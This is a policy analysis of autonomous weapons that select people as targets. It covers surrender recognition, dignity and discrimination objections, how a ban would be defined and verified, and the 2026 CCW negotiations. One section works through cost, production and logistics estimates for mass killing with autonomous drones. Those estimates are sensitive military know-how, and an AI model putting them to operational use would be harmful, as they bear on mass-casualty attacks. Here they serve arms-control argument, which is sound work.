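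A weapon on a long leash may search a wide area for a long time, and nobody has checked whether the particular people it strikes have surrendered. Sparrow is undecided about such uses. If the chance of hitting someone who has surrendered is low enough, a commander might be able to accept responsibility for that risk. But if attackers owe precautions to each individual, a low average risk may not be enough.

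The risk also grows with the number of people the weapon could strike. If each of *n* soldiers independently has a probability *q* of surrendering before the weapon stops, the chance that at least one surrenders is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 2%, an invented figure, that chance is about 15% for eight soldiers in a trench and 87% for a hundred spread across a valley. Soldiers often surrender together, so their chances are not independent in practice. Still, a commander who has to judge every possible strike in advance, as the ICRC requires, could attempt this for the trench but hardly for the valley.

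The twenty-minute search of the trench falls between Sparrow's two categories. It is shorter than the torpedo's run, but no one chose the man the drone will find, whereas a person chose the ship the torpedo was fired at. A one-minute flight to the same trench, while an observer watches the soldiers in it firing, is much closer to a tight leash.

### Which uses could be lawful?

Some military lawyers think existing law is enough to decide these cases. Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop* (2013) describes that law as a balance that states have struck between winning wars and limiting harm, and warns that misreading the rules would upset that balance. Schuller doubts that the law needs to change, and wants lawyers to assess each weapon on its own facts. But he thinks the law forbids systems so capable and autonomous that nobody can reasonably predict whether their use would be lawful.

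Schuller's imaginary "Surrender Bot" shows how a weapon could break existing rules even if it spared everyone who was wounded or had surrendered. The robot carries a laser and learns during battle how to make enemies give up. It learns that injuring one man so that he screams persuades the others to surrender. The law forbids causing unnecessary suffering, but Schuller sees no obvious way to express that rule as a number that a machine could apply.

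The legal argument rules out several uses. An army could not lawfully send a drone to attack "armed men" in a town where civilians carry guns, or use a weapon whose criteria for choosing people change unpredictably after launch. It could hardly justify letting a weapon that cannot recognise surrender search for long periods unsupervised, or sending repeated waves of such weapons against the same group of soldiers.

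A brief attack on uniformed soldiers is much harder to rule out if there are no civilians in the area and someone is watching the soldiers. The ICRC's objection still applies, because a soldier might surrender in the last minute, but that can also happen with many lawful weapons. There is also a fair case for a weapon that attacks only people who are firing, if it can reliably detect who is firing and stops attacking them when they stop firing.

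Clearing an area of civilians does not by itself make it lawful to use a weapon that selects people. A sentry gun in an empty border zone would not have to tell farmers from soldiers, but in wartime the person walking towards it might be an enemy soldier coming to surrender. The longer the gun stays on, the less its user can know about who will approach it.

Better technology would change some of these answers. If software could reliably recognise surrender and helplessness, a commander would have good grounds to predict that the weapon's strikes would be lawful, as the ICRC demands. The ICRC denies that developers can reduce such judgements to a formula. That is partly a prediction about what machines can do, and it is less convincing now that language models can interpret situations nobody listed in advance. However, none of the detection tests described earlier measured this ability.

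Sparrow offers three possible standards for how reliable the software would have to be: the performance of real soldiers, the performance of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or near-perfection. Heller's case relies heavily on how badly real soldiers judge under stress. But the law protects people whom an attacker *should* recognise as helpless, so it already expects more of soldiers than they often achieve. The second standard therefore fits the law best, and an army could not meet it merely by showing that its drone made fewer mistakes than frightened or careless troops.

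Other difficulties would remain even with excellent software. No camera can show whom the woman on the phone is calling, and a drone that recognises a surrender still cannot take a prisoner. The ICRC also has ethical objections to machines that target people, including the loss of human dignity, and better recognition would not answer those objections.

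## Should weapons triggered by recognising a person be a category of their own?

If a searching drone never mistook a medic for a soldier and recognised every surrender, most of the legal case against it would disappear, but many critics would still want to ban it. They think weapons triggered by recognising a person, however accurate, should be a separate category with stricter rules than weapons triggered by recognising an object. Their main reasons are that such weapons violate human dignity, let users target particular kinds of people, and could make mass killing cheap.

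### Dignity and dehumanisation

*Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a briefing by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, describes the wrong as reducing people to data that then determine whether they die. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, thought a human being should "decide afresh" each time whether to use force.

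Article 36 adds that people deciding on an attack can choose not to make it, even when the target is lawful. George Orwell made such a choice in the Spanish Civil War, when he saw an enemy soldier running along a trench half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because the man was so plainly a fellow creature. The user of a searching drone has already decided to attack anyone who matches the profile, whatever that person is doing when the drone finds them.

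Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that the dignity objection concerns how someone dies and does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* likewise describes the enduring ethical arguments as those that hold in war and peace, for simple and advanced machines. The dignity objection therefore supports a separate category for weapons triggered by recognising a person, whereas a high error rate supports a performance standard, which a weapon might one day meet.

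Heller replies that most modern weapons treat people no better. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. Gunners who trace incoming shells by radar fire back at the source without seeing who is there. Even Sparrow, who has argued that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity, accepts that a robot could be seen as a tool one person uses to try to kill another.

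Heller also doubts that victims care what kills them. The legal scholar Ozlem Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people fear drones more than soldiers, but those drones had pilots. Someone under attack usually can't tell whether a person or software chose them, and many future weapons will switch between the two modes. Humans also kill in undignified ways, such as with bayonets and flamethrowers. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh suggests that a human killer may even be worse, because the victim knows that the killer could show pity and won't.

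Victims may care most about not being attacked by mistake. An American crew killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul after mistaking him for a bomber, and he would presumably have preferred whichever system was less likely to make that mistake.

Heller's comparison with bombing defeats the claim that every death in war needs its own human decision, because armies abandoned that standard long ago. The comparison is weaker when an autonomous drone replaces a rifleman or a drone pilot, who would have seen the target and could have shown mercy, a chance that shelling never offered. That chance does not always help, since the Russian drone pilots who attacked civilians in Kherson were watching them on live video.

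Mines are a poor precedent for either side. An anti-personnel mine registers a person only as pressure on a plate, and most states have banned it, but the ICRC explains that they did so because mines kill indiscriminately. The ban shows that states will regulate a weapon by what triggers it, but not that they consider being killed by a sensor-triggered weapon a special indignity.

Some philosophers hold that no improvement in accuracy could outweigh dignity. Heller concedes that he can't refute them, because the disagreement is over premises. But if a weapon cut civilian deaths in a war from 10,000 to 1,000, a ban based on dignity alone would lead to 9,000 more deaths, which few people would choose. Duncan Purves and two colleagues, who object that such weapons cannot act for the right reasons, accept that a reduction on that scale might override their objection. Nobody has shown that person-seeking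 weapons would save lives on anything like this scale, though, so for now dignity counts against them and there is no proven benefit to weigh against it.

The objection also fits the proposed category imperfectly. It applies only to weapons that sense people if the wrong is that sensors reduce someone to data, but if the wrong is that no human decided on the death, it also covers the crew of a tank that an autonomous weapon destroys. The ICRC (2021) cites research that found the ethical concerns are greater when the target is a person, but could also arise when the target is an aircraft, vehicle or building with people inside.

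### Choosing people by sex, age, ethnicity or face

A target profile can describe a kind of person as well as people in general. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (Aguirre, 2020) lists ethnic group, language, clothing and individual identity as possible ways to select targets. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on such weapons. He thinks being able to select targets this way would make people more willing to use the weapons, because it would ease the moral qualms that normally discourage mass killing.

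The laws of war already forbid adverse distinction, which means giving people worse protection because of their race, sex, religion or similar traits. Article 36 thinks it is especially hard to justify attacking people for traits they cannot easily change. A civilian man of 25 can't change his sex or age the way a soldier can take off a uniform.

This objection applies to some target profiles but not others:

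| Target profile | Basis for selection | Does it single out a group unfairly? |
|---|---|---|
| Any person in the area | Presence | No, but it protects nobody |
| Person in enemy uniform | Dress that indicates military status | No |
| Person firing at troops | Conduct | No |
| Man aged 18 to 45 | Sex and age | Yes |
| Person who appears to belong to an ethnic group | Skin colour, dress or speech | Yes |
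| A named commander's face | Identity | No, but the user could load anyone's face |

The commander's face is the most specific profile in the table, and he may be a lawful target, but the same software could be given a list of journalists instead. Aguirre argues that autonomous weapons would remove many obstacles to assassination, including the risk of capture and most people's aversion to killing. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could spread to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

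Designers might try to use the same traits to protect people. Aguirre, for example, suggests that weapons could be built never to target children. If the profile otherwise requires an enemy uniform, such an exemption can only reduce the number of people attacked. But if the profile is "any adult" and the designers exempt women, the profile becomes "any man". An exemption protects people fairly only if the rest of the profile already describes lawful targets.

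A rule against selecting by sex or ethnicity would therefore deal with openly discriminatory profiles without banning all recognition of people. It would be harder to apply to profiles that software learns from images, because the software might learn to rely on a style of dress that one group wears even if developers never mentioned ethnicity. Unequal error rates between groups would have a similar effect.

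Even a perfectly fair profile can put a burden on civilians. Article 36 considers the proposal to clear people from an area before using a weapon there. It argues that anyone who remains may have to show that they are not a target, although the law puts that burden on the attacker. A farmer might have to stop carrying a long-handled hoe because of how it looks from above.

Enforcement is the best reason to extend the rule to all weapons that seek people. An inspector could find nothing discriminatory in a drone programmed to attack people in uniform, and a week later its owner could load a profile for an ethnic group. A ban on every profile that describes people would at least make both versions illegal.

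### Mass killing at $400 a death

Aguirre also argues that small anti-personnel drones could become weapons of mass destruction, which he defines as weapons that let one person kill many others without much organisational support. Killing 100,000 people with rifles takes an army, but with drones that find their own victims, the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones the attacker can afford.

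He assumes that mass production could bring the price of a tiny drone with an explosive charge down to $100. He doubles that to cover delivery and supposes that half the drones succeed, each killing one person:

$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400 per death

On these assumptions, killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and cost $40 million. A single nuclear warhead could kill as many people, but each one costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, after billions spent on development. Aguirre adds that the drones would leave buildings standing, which would make them more useful for seizing territory. He also says they might all fit in one 40-foot shipping container.

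In the comments under Aguirre's post, Bogosian, the former artilleryman who defends autonomous weapons, disputed nearly every step. He wrote that a $100 drone could fly only about 100 metres, while models with a range of several kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. At 20 kilometres an hour, a swarm released from one place would need half an hour to reach everyone within ten kilometres. By then people would have heard the explosions, warned each other by phone and gone indoors. He added that most people are inside buildings or vehicles at any time, and that the drones would soon run out of power. He also thought that no terrorist group could produce hundreds of thousands of them.

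Aguirre replied that this assumed attackers would improve their weapons only slightly while defenders protected every public place. He agreed that terrorists were not the main danger. He was more worried about smaller states that might build or buy such weapons, and about groups that might later get hold of them.

The war in Ukraine has since tested some of these assumptions. Small attack drones there typically cost around $500, five times Aguirre's figure. With his other assumptions unchanged, the cost would be $2,000 per death, or $200 million for 100,000 deaths. If only 15% of the drones succeeded, as CSIS found for strikes without autonomous navigation, it would rise to about $6,700 per death, or $670 million. That is far more than Aguirre estimated, but many governments could still afford it.

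Production is no longer an obstacle for a state. Ukraine's industry built nearly two million drones in 2024, so 200,000 would be about five weeks' output. Range is also less of a problem because drones in this price class now regularly fly ten kilometres or more.

Fitting 200,000 drones into a single container still looks unrealistic. A 40-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which is a third of a litre per drone, roughly the volume of a drinks can. At ten litres each, the drones would fill about 30 containers. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from lorries against air bases deep inside Russia, but it had spent a year and a half preparing the operation, and people piloted the drones.

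The evidence on defence is mixed. Jamming does little to stop a drone that needs no radio link. Nets and interceptors can stop some drones, with or without a radio link, but few cities have them in peacetime. Russian drones killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson, where people knew the danger and had time to adapt. That is a terrible toll, but nowhere near mass destruction. However, each of those drones needed a pilot, which limited how many could attack at once. Autonomy would remove that limit, and people attacked by surprise would not have learned to hide.

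A state could therefore probably carry out a massacre of this kind, though at a higher cost and with much more preparation than Aguirre supposed. Nobody has done so yet, and his figure for deaths per drone is still a guess.

This supports treating person-seeking weapons separately from anti-vehicle ones, because an anti-tank swarm has no targets left once the tanks are destroyed. One reader asked Aguirre why anti-vehicle weapons would be less likely to hit civilians, since they could also attack civilian cars. Aguirre answered that people could misuse an anti-tank weapon but would mostly use it on tanks. The argument doesn't apply equally to every weapon that targets people. A sentry gun fixed to a border post recognises people but cannot pursue a city's population. A swarm that attacked anything warm and upright would be just as dangerous as one with sophisticated recognition software.

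Aguirre also fears that autonomous weapons could start or escalate a nuclear war. This gives little support to a separate category for weapons triggered by recognising a person, because much of the risk he describes comes from machines reacting to each other too fast for anyone to intervene.

### Where the boundary would lie

The ICRC's 2026 paper proposes wording for a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and on those with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". The first phrase closely follows the 1997 mine treaty, and the second is meant for cameras and software. The wording remains a proposal because the CCW's member states could not agree in November 2026 on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

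One way to apply this wording is to ask whether the weapon would still strike if nobody were there. A weapon that recognises tanks would also hit an empty one, so the ban does not cover using it against a crewed tank, even though the crew will probably die.

A *motorcycle with a rider* is harder to classify. Russian assault troops in Ukraine often ride motorcycles, and an army could describe its target as a vehicle. But the rider makes up much of the visible shape, and software trained on pictures of motorcycles in use may not recognise a parked one. If it doesn't, the target profile represents a person on a machine. The ICRC's proposals would rule out this weapon anyway, because they limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and an ordinary motorcycle isn't one.

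A developer might also claim that a weapon targets *a rifle in someone's hands*, and that the rifle is an object. If the weapon ignores rifles leaning against a wall, a person is part of the trigger. If it attacks those rifles too, its design may still show that it is meant to harm people. For example, it may carry a fragmentation charge, which is made to wound people and isn't needed to destroy a rifle. A ban that accepted the developer's claim would be almost useless, since most soldiers carry rifles.

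A *machine-gun position* could be classed as an object or as people, depending on the target profile. A profile based on the gun's barrel and tripod would match an abandoned gun, so it describes an object. A profile based on the flash of firing also seems to describe an object, but it would match rifles too, so a drone using it could kill everyone shooting from a trench. States could count mounted guns as equipment and hand-held weapons as part of the person holding them. This is somewhat arbitrary, since an attack on a mounted gun can also kill the gunner, but it would prevent armies from relabelling infantry as a collection of objects.

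Some sentry guns might fire tear gas or rubber bullets. Article 36 objects to definitions that depend on lethality, because a weapon can wrong or injure people without killing them. Aguirre notes that turning a non-lethal weapon into a lethal one could require little more than putting the same software on different hardware. Including non-lethal guns in the category would therefore close a loophole, but the states in the CCW have framed their talks around "lethal" weapons.

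Finally, an anti-tank weapon might *recognise people in order to spare them*, and abort if it detected civilians beside the tank. Their presence would prevent a strike instead of triggering one, so the ICRC's wording would allow this useful safeguard, while a ban on "human recognition" would remove it. A treaty should therefore define the category by what triggers the strike, not by what the software can recognise.

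Members of the mine treaty have been able to apply its ban to the great majority of anti-personnel mines, even though they have disputed borderline cases for decades. The treaty permits anti-vehicle mines, but some of these have tripwires or sensitive fuses that a person walking past can set off, and members still disagree about whether the treaty bans them.

### Would a ban lead to larger warheads?

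If armies are banned from using autonomous weapons to strike people directly, they might attack the vehicles and buildings around those people instead. If four soldiers were in a farmhouse with a family next door, a person-seeking drone with a small charge might kill the soldiers one at a time as they came out. A weapon aimed at the farmhouse would need a warhead large enough to destroy it, and the blast might kill the family.

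The ICRC's full proposal mostly avoids this result for autonomous weapons. It would allow them to target only military objectives by nature, which excludes a farmhouse, and would keep them away from civilians. The objection is much stronger against a ban adopted without those limits. The draft that states discussed in August 2026 contained neither the ban nor the limit to military objectives by nature.

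But an army could still attack the farmhouse with artillery or a guided bomb. In many cases it could send a piloted drone, which would remain legal and could carry the same small charge. Heavy jamming might stop the piloted drone, and the ban could then leave a commander to choose between firing a shell and not attacking. The rule on precautions may forbid the shell if the family is likely to die, but commanders often judge such risks differently from the people who live next door.

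States accepted a similar oddity in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, when they renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grams but kept heavier ones. The small projectiles would have exploded inside individual soldiers and caused needless suffering, whereas armies considered artillery shells indispensable. The ICRC counts the declaration among the most successful bans. It also notes that rules protecting people from particular weapons have not stopped armies from developing versions for use against objects, though this is less reassuring if those versions kill more people.

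A ban could increase civilian deaths if armies mainly used shelling in place of person-seeking drones, but it probably wouldn't if they mainly used infantry and piloted drones. This risk is a good reason to combine a ban with limits on attacking buildings and vehicles, but a weak reason to exempt person-seeking weapons altogether.

### Designed to strike people, or used to strike them

Existing treaties and customary rules test either what a weapon is designed to do or how it is used. The ban on blinding lasers covers those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The rule on exploding bullets, in its modern form, forbids their anti-personnel use. The ICRC's proposal for autonomous weapons applies to those "designed or used" to target people, so a weapon that met either test would be covered.

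Officials can apply a design test before anyone gets hurt, by examining the warhead, the training images and the manufacturer's instructions, and can refuse to buy or export the weapon. But a manufacturer can avoid the test by building a weapon for several purposes. Article 36 describes a German army paper from 2019 that singled out autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against people, but excluded those that serve multiple purposes. A drone sold for attacking "vehicles and personnel" might escape a rule written that way.

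A test based on use would cover that drone as soon as someone set it to attack people. It would also cover a weapon designed for trucks that soldiers later modify. But the test usually applies only after an attack, and investigators would need to know which profile was active. If the drone destroyed itself and sent back no data, they might find a dead soldier beside a burnt-out truck and have no way to tell which had triggered the strike.

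Software makes the difference between the tests more important than it was for mines. If a drone's software can already label both trucks and people, changing which label triggers a strike may only require changing a setting, whereas no software update could make an anti-vehicle mine seek out people. The change is almost as small for a piloted drone that can track a person its operator has selected, if it can also search for people by itself. The ICRC warns that armed groups as well as states may modify or misuse such weapons.

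The ICRC argues that states must carry out a new legal review whenever a modification changes a weapon's function or effects. A drone would therefore be reviewed as a new weapon if a software update added people to its target profile, even if it looked the same. This requirement helps with armies that follow the rules, but it doesn't stop a unit from changing the setting in the field.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem by permitting toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, such as purifying water with chlorine, and banning them as weapons. Inspectors can at least compare the quantity of a chemical with its stated use. A target profile would be harder to check because an army can copy it to thousands of drones and delete it before an inspection.

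Manufacturers could make anti-vehicle weapons harder to convert for use against people by locking the list of permitted targets, requiring authorisation for every change, and keeping a record that users cannot erase. They could also remove the weapons' ability to recognise people. But a weapon without that ability could not detect a child walking up to a targeted truck and abort the strike. Treaty negotiators would have to choose between making weapons harder to turn against people and letting them detect the people they should spare.

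## Where do governments stand on banning weapons that target people?

Treaty negotiators have distinguished between people and objects as targets before. Two agreements from the 1990s ban weapons meant to be used against people but allow similar weapons against equipment.

### The bans on mines and blinding lasers

The 1997 mine treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Mines that respond to vehicles fall outside the definition. A year earlier, CCW members had agreed on rules for mines "primarily designed" to be set off by people. The treaty's negotiators left out "primarily", which made it harder for an army to keep a mine by giving it a second purpose.

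The CCW's members failed to agree on a full ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, so Canada invited the governments that wanted one to write it outside the CCW. They signed it fourteen months later. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined, but the legal trade in these mines almost stopped. A ban can therefore change behaviour even if the countries with the largest armies don't join.

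A ban can also lose members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty after years of membership, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. In March 2026 ThePrint listed these withdrawals among the difficulties surrounding the talks on autonomous weapons.

CCW members adopted the protocol banning blinding lasers by consensus in 1995. It covers laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". Armies may still use lasers against optical equipment, and the protocol doesn't cover blindness that such use causes incidentally. A similarly worded ban on person-seeking weapons would also cover a drone sold for use against both vehicles and people.

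The United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban on blinding lasers, so major powers can agree to protect people from a weapon they may still use against objects. But they gave up little, because hardly any army relied on blinding lasers. Person-seeking drones could be much more useful to an army that is short of infantry, and developers in Russia and Ukraine are already experimenting with drones that find their own targets.

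### American and Ukrainian rules

The US Department of Defense has treated human targets differently since its first directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The directive waived the usual approval by senior officials for supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". A gun that picked out attacking soldiers therefore still needed that approval, unlike one that shot down incoming rockets.

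The 2023 version keeps this distinction in different words, exempting supervised weapons that "select and engage materiel targets". It adds an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets. Neither version bans weapons that target people. Three senior officials can approve such a weapon, and the deputy defence secretary can waive their review if the military need is urgent.

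The president's order of June 2026 gave the department until early September to revise the directive. If a revision removed the word "materiel" from the exemptions, a supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets could go into service without senior review.

Ukraine's stated rule against attacks without human involvement is stricter, but in practice it seems to apply only to human targets, since Ukraine uses automated turrets against drones. This is some evidence that an army can keep separate rules for human and other targets even while fighting for its country's survival. The evidence is weaker because Ukrainian officials are discussing looser rules with manufacturers, and because of the reported 2024 test near Chasiv Yar.

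Both governments can change their rules without asking anyone else. A treaty would make that harder.

### The proposal for an international ban

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states ban autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". A few governments took up the idea of specifically protecting people, including the State of Palestine, which proposed such a ban to the CCW's expert group in 2023.

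That October the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross". They asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. By March 2026 the chair of the expert group, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had said that states would realistically miss the deadline.

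Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quoted the warning that "we are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". They urged states to use November's CCW Review Conference, which takes place about every five years, to start negotiating a binding treaty.

A ban on targeting people received little attention in the official talks. Reaching Critical Will reported that some participants asked for an explicit ban at an informal meeting before the expert group's March session. But in August Stop Killer Robots (2026) still listed it among the issues "not under discussion" in the group. The campaign advised states to start negotiations first and address the ban during them. That approach made it easier for governments to support a treaty without saying whether it should protect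 soldiers from weapons that select people as targets.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after three years of work on possible elements of an agreement. The elements restate existing law, call for control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable, but they do not include a ban on targeting people.

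An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closer to a ban. It would have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and restricted them to "military objects". Taken literally, that rules out targeting people, because a soldier is not an object. But the limit's stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians, and the draft used "should", which is weaker than a legal duty. The limit was gone by July 2026, and the ICRC asked states to restore it as a restriction to military objectives by nature.

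The text became weaker again in the final week, when In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

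The group faced this kind of problem repeatedly. A paragraph that only repeated existing law added little protection, but some delegations would not accept one that went further. Because the group worked by consensus, deleting the paragraph was the easiest solution.

Delegations described other losses the following week at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, according to automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil regretted the loss of requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that their use be traceable. Ireland regretted the removal of legal reviews of modified weapons, and Norway the removal of a rule that people must authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced some fundamental changes at the last minute.

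The loss of Norway's rule matters most for volitional targeting. The December draft would have required people to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission. That would have ruled out a drone that started by attacking riflemen and later added men with radios to its targets. The final report leaves this question for later talks.

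The group did agree on a working definition, after years of failing to do so. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. A drone that can find and attack people by itself would therefore count even if its maker sold it mainly for tracking targets picked by an operator.

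He also clarified that a "specific group of targets", the phrase that causes trouble in the American directive, means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon falls under the definition if they give it only a class of target and it determines which members to attack. The definition therefore covers a drone sent to search for "soldiers in this trench", but might not cover one restricted to eight men whom the commander has identified.

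The definition is provisional, and states may still exclude some systems from it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) asks in its subtitle whether the result is "consensus without agreement". Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations and should not become the basis for a binding treaty, while other governments accepted it because they wanted to use it as the basis for one.

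Human Rights Watch nevertheless judged the report a sufficient basis for negotiations in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The ICRC agreed, and said that states should resolve the missing ban on anti-personnel weapons during those negotiations rather than delay them because of it.

### Two more years of talks

The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked in a video message for a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The delegates instead gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and did not decide whether it would be legally binding. They will meet in March and August 2027.

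About 100 countries wanted binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators then argued over a few words until after four in the morning. The Swiss chair called the agreement to hold talks a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that supports new law called it "disappointing but could have been much worse".

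The diplomat's assessment seems about right. Supporters of a treaty secured an aim and two years to pursue it, but the talks are not required to produce a treaty or a ban on targeting people, and any of the CCW's 128 members can block an agreement. Drones that find their own targets may also become widespread before the talks are due to end. A Ukrainian developer expected this to happen within 18 months of early 2026.

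### What individual governments want

At the September meeting, governments said what they wanted from the next round of talks. The table combines those statements with the positions reported in November and China's 2022 paper.

| Country | Binding rules | Preferred next step |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Several years of detailed work on how existing law applies |
| Russia | Opposed | A forum for discussion |
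| China | Open to banning a very narrow class of weapon | A mandate that everyone can accept |
| Israel | Opposed | Further discussion in the CCW |
| India | Did not call for them | More time for structured deliberation |
| United Kingdom | Did not call for them | A new mandate with broad support |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument | Negotiations, or another mandate if consensus requires it |
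| Germany | Did not specify | Further work on a "meaningful instrument" |
| Peru | Wants some systems prohibited and others regulated | Turning the agreed elements into more specific provisions |

Russia told the meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it had heard no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That might be true of some uses, but it isn't a reason to leave the others unrestricted.

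The American delegation welcomed the report and proposed more meetings each year, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. Some of this would help, since the group had run out of time on several technical questions. But Panama, which wants a treaty, doubted the value of repeating the discussions of the past ten years. It proposed cutting the meetings to at most five days if the new mandate resembled the old one, given Geneva's busy disarmament calendar.

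India warned against stigmatising new technology or obstructing legitimate research. Its concern has some basis, because software that identifies people also helps rescue teams. However, a ban defined by what triggers a strike would not restrict that use.

Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed out. The mine treaty is a partial counterexample, because it changed the behaviour of some states that never joined. However, armies can buy or build person-seeking drones made largely from commercial parts and software, so ending the trade in finished weapons would achieve less than it did for mines.

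States could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW that includes a ban on targeting people, and they would not need Russian or American consent. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider this route. But South Africa, which favours a treaty, warned that separate processes would deepen divisions, and Russia called talks elsewhere counterproductive. Governments therefore have to weigh a stronger treaty that fewer major military powers would join against a weaker one that more of them might join.

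None of the 26 governments that spoke in the September debate explicitly asked for a ban on targeting people. Panama came closest, by calling for prohibitions in line with the joint appeal by Guterres and Spoljaric. Only the ICRC explicitly mentioned such a ban. This shows that the ban was not a priority even for most supporters of a treaty. It doesn't prove that the governments oppose the ban, since many wanted to leave difficult questions for the negotiations.

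The headline figures for international support can obscure where governments stand on banning weapons that target people. By September 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

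At least 65 of the states that voted for the resolution are therefore missing from the campaign's count of treaty supporters. None of these figures measures support for a ban on targeting people, which is probably much lower.

### What Trump and Xi agreed about human control

The American and Chinese presidents also discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a broader aim that does not mention weapons.

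Even Bessent's version would leave most of the dispute unresolved. A commander who sets a target profile and launches a searching drone is involved in the attack, although nobody approves the individual strikes. A rule that a person must approve each attack on a human being would exclude that drone, but neither government described the agreement as including such a rule.

### What could inspectors check?

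If states agreed on a ban, they would need a way to check whether others were complying. The mine treaty relies mainly on annual reports from its members, which volunteers and campaigners check against what they find on the ground. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections. The expert group's December 2025 draft provided for national legal reviews, internal investigations and voluntary exchanges of information, but no outside inspectors.

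Inspectors could examine a drone's warhead, sensors and computer without seeing its software. A warhead suited to armour would be some evidence that the drone is meant for vehicles, while one suited to people would need explaining. But hardware cannot show whether the drone would select and attack people autonomously, because an operator may legally use a small fragmentation charge with a piloted drone, and the same drone may have an autonomous mode.

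Inspectors could learn more from a demonstration. With the warhead removed, they could present the weapon with vehicles, empty equipment and volunteers, and record what made it start an attack. The weapon could pass even if it recognised the volunteers, as long as their presence stopped the attack and never triggered it. This would test the distinction a ban needs to draw. But the results would apply only to that weapon with that software in those conditions, and its owner might load a different target profile the next day.

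To address this, the inspectors could record a cryptographic fingerprint of the software they had tested. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Inspectors could later compare the fingerprints of weapons in storage with the approved one, without reading the software. They would need a trustworthy way to obtain the fingerprint, because a modified weapon could report the approved code. The comparison would also have to include the target profile and settings, since a single setting may determine whether people are targets.

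Inspectors could check a random sample of weapons instead of every one. If an army had secretly altered a fraction *a* of its drones, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* would be about 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. With 1% altered, a sample of 300 would give a chance of about 95%, and 300 is a manageable number to check in an army with 10,000 drones. But the sample has to come from the whole stock, and the army must not have time to restore the approved software first. Reloading software could take minutes, so it would be easier than destroying thousands of hidden mines before an inspection.

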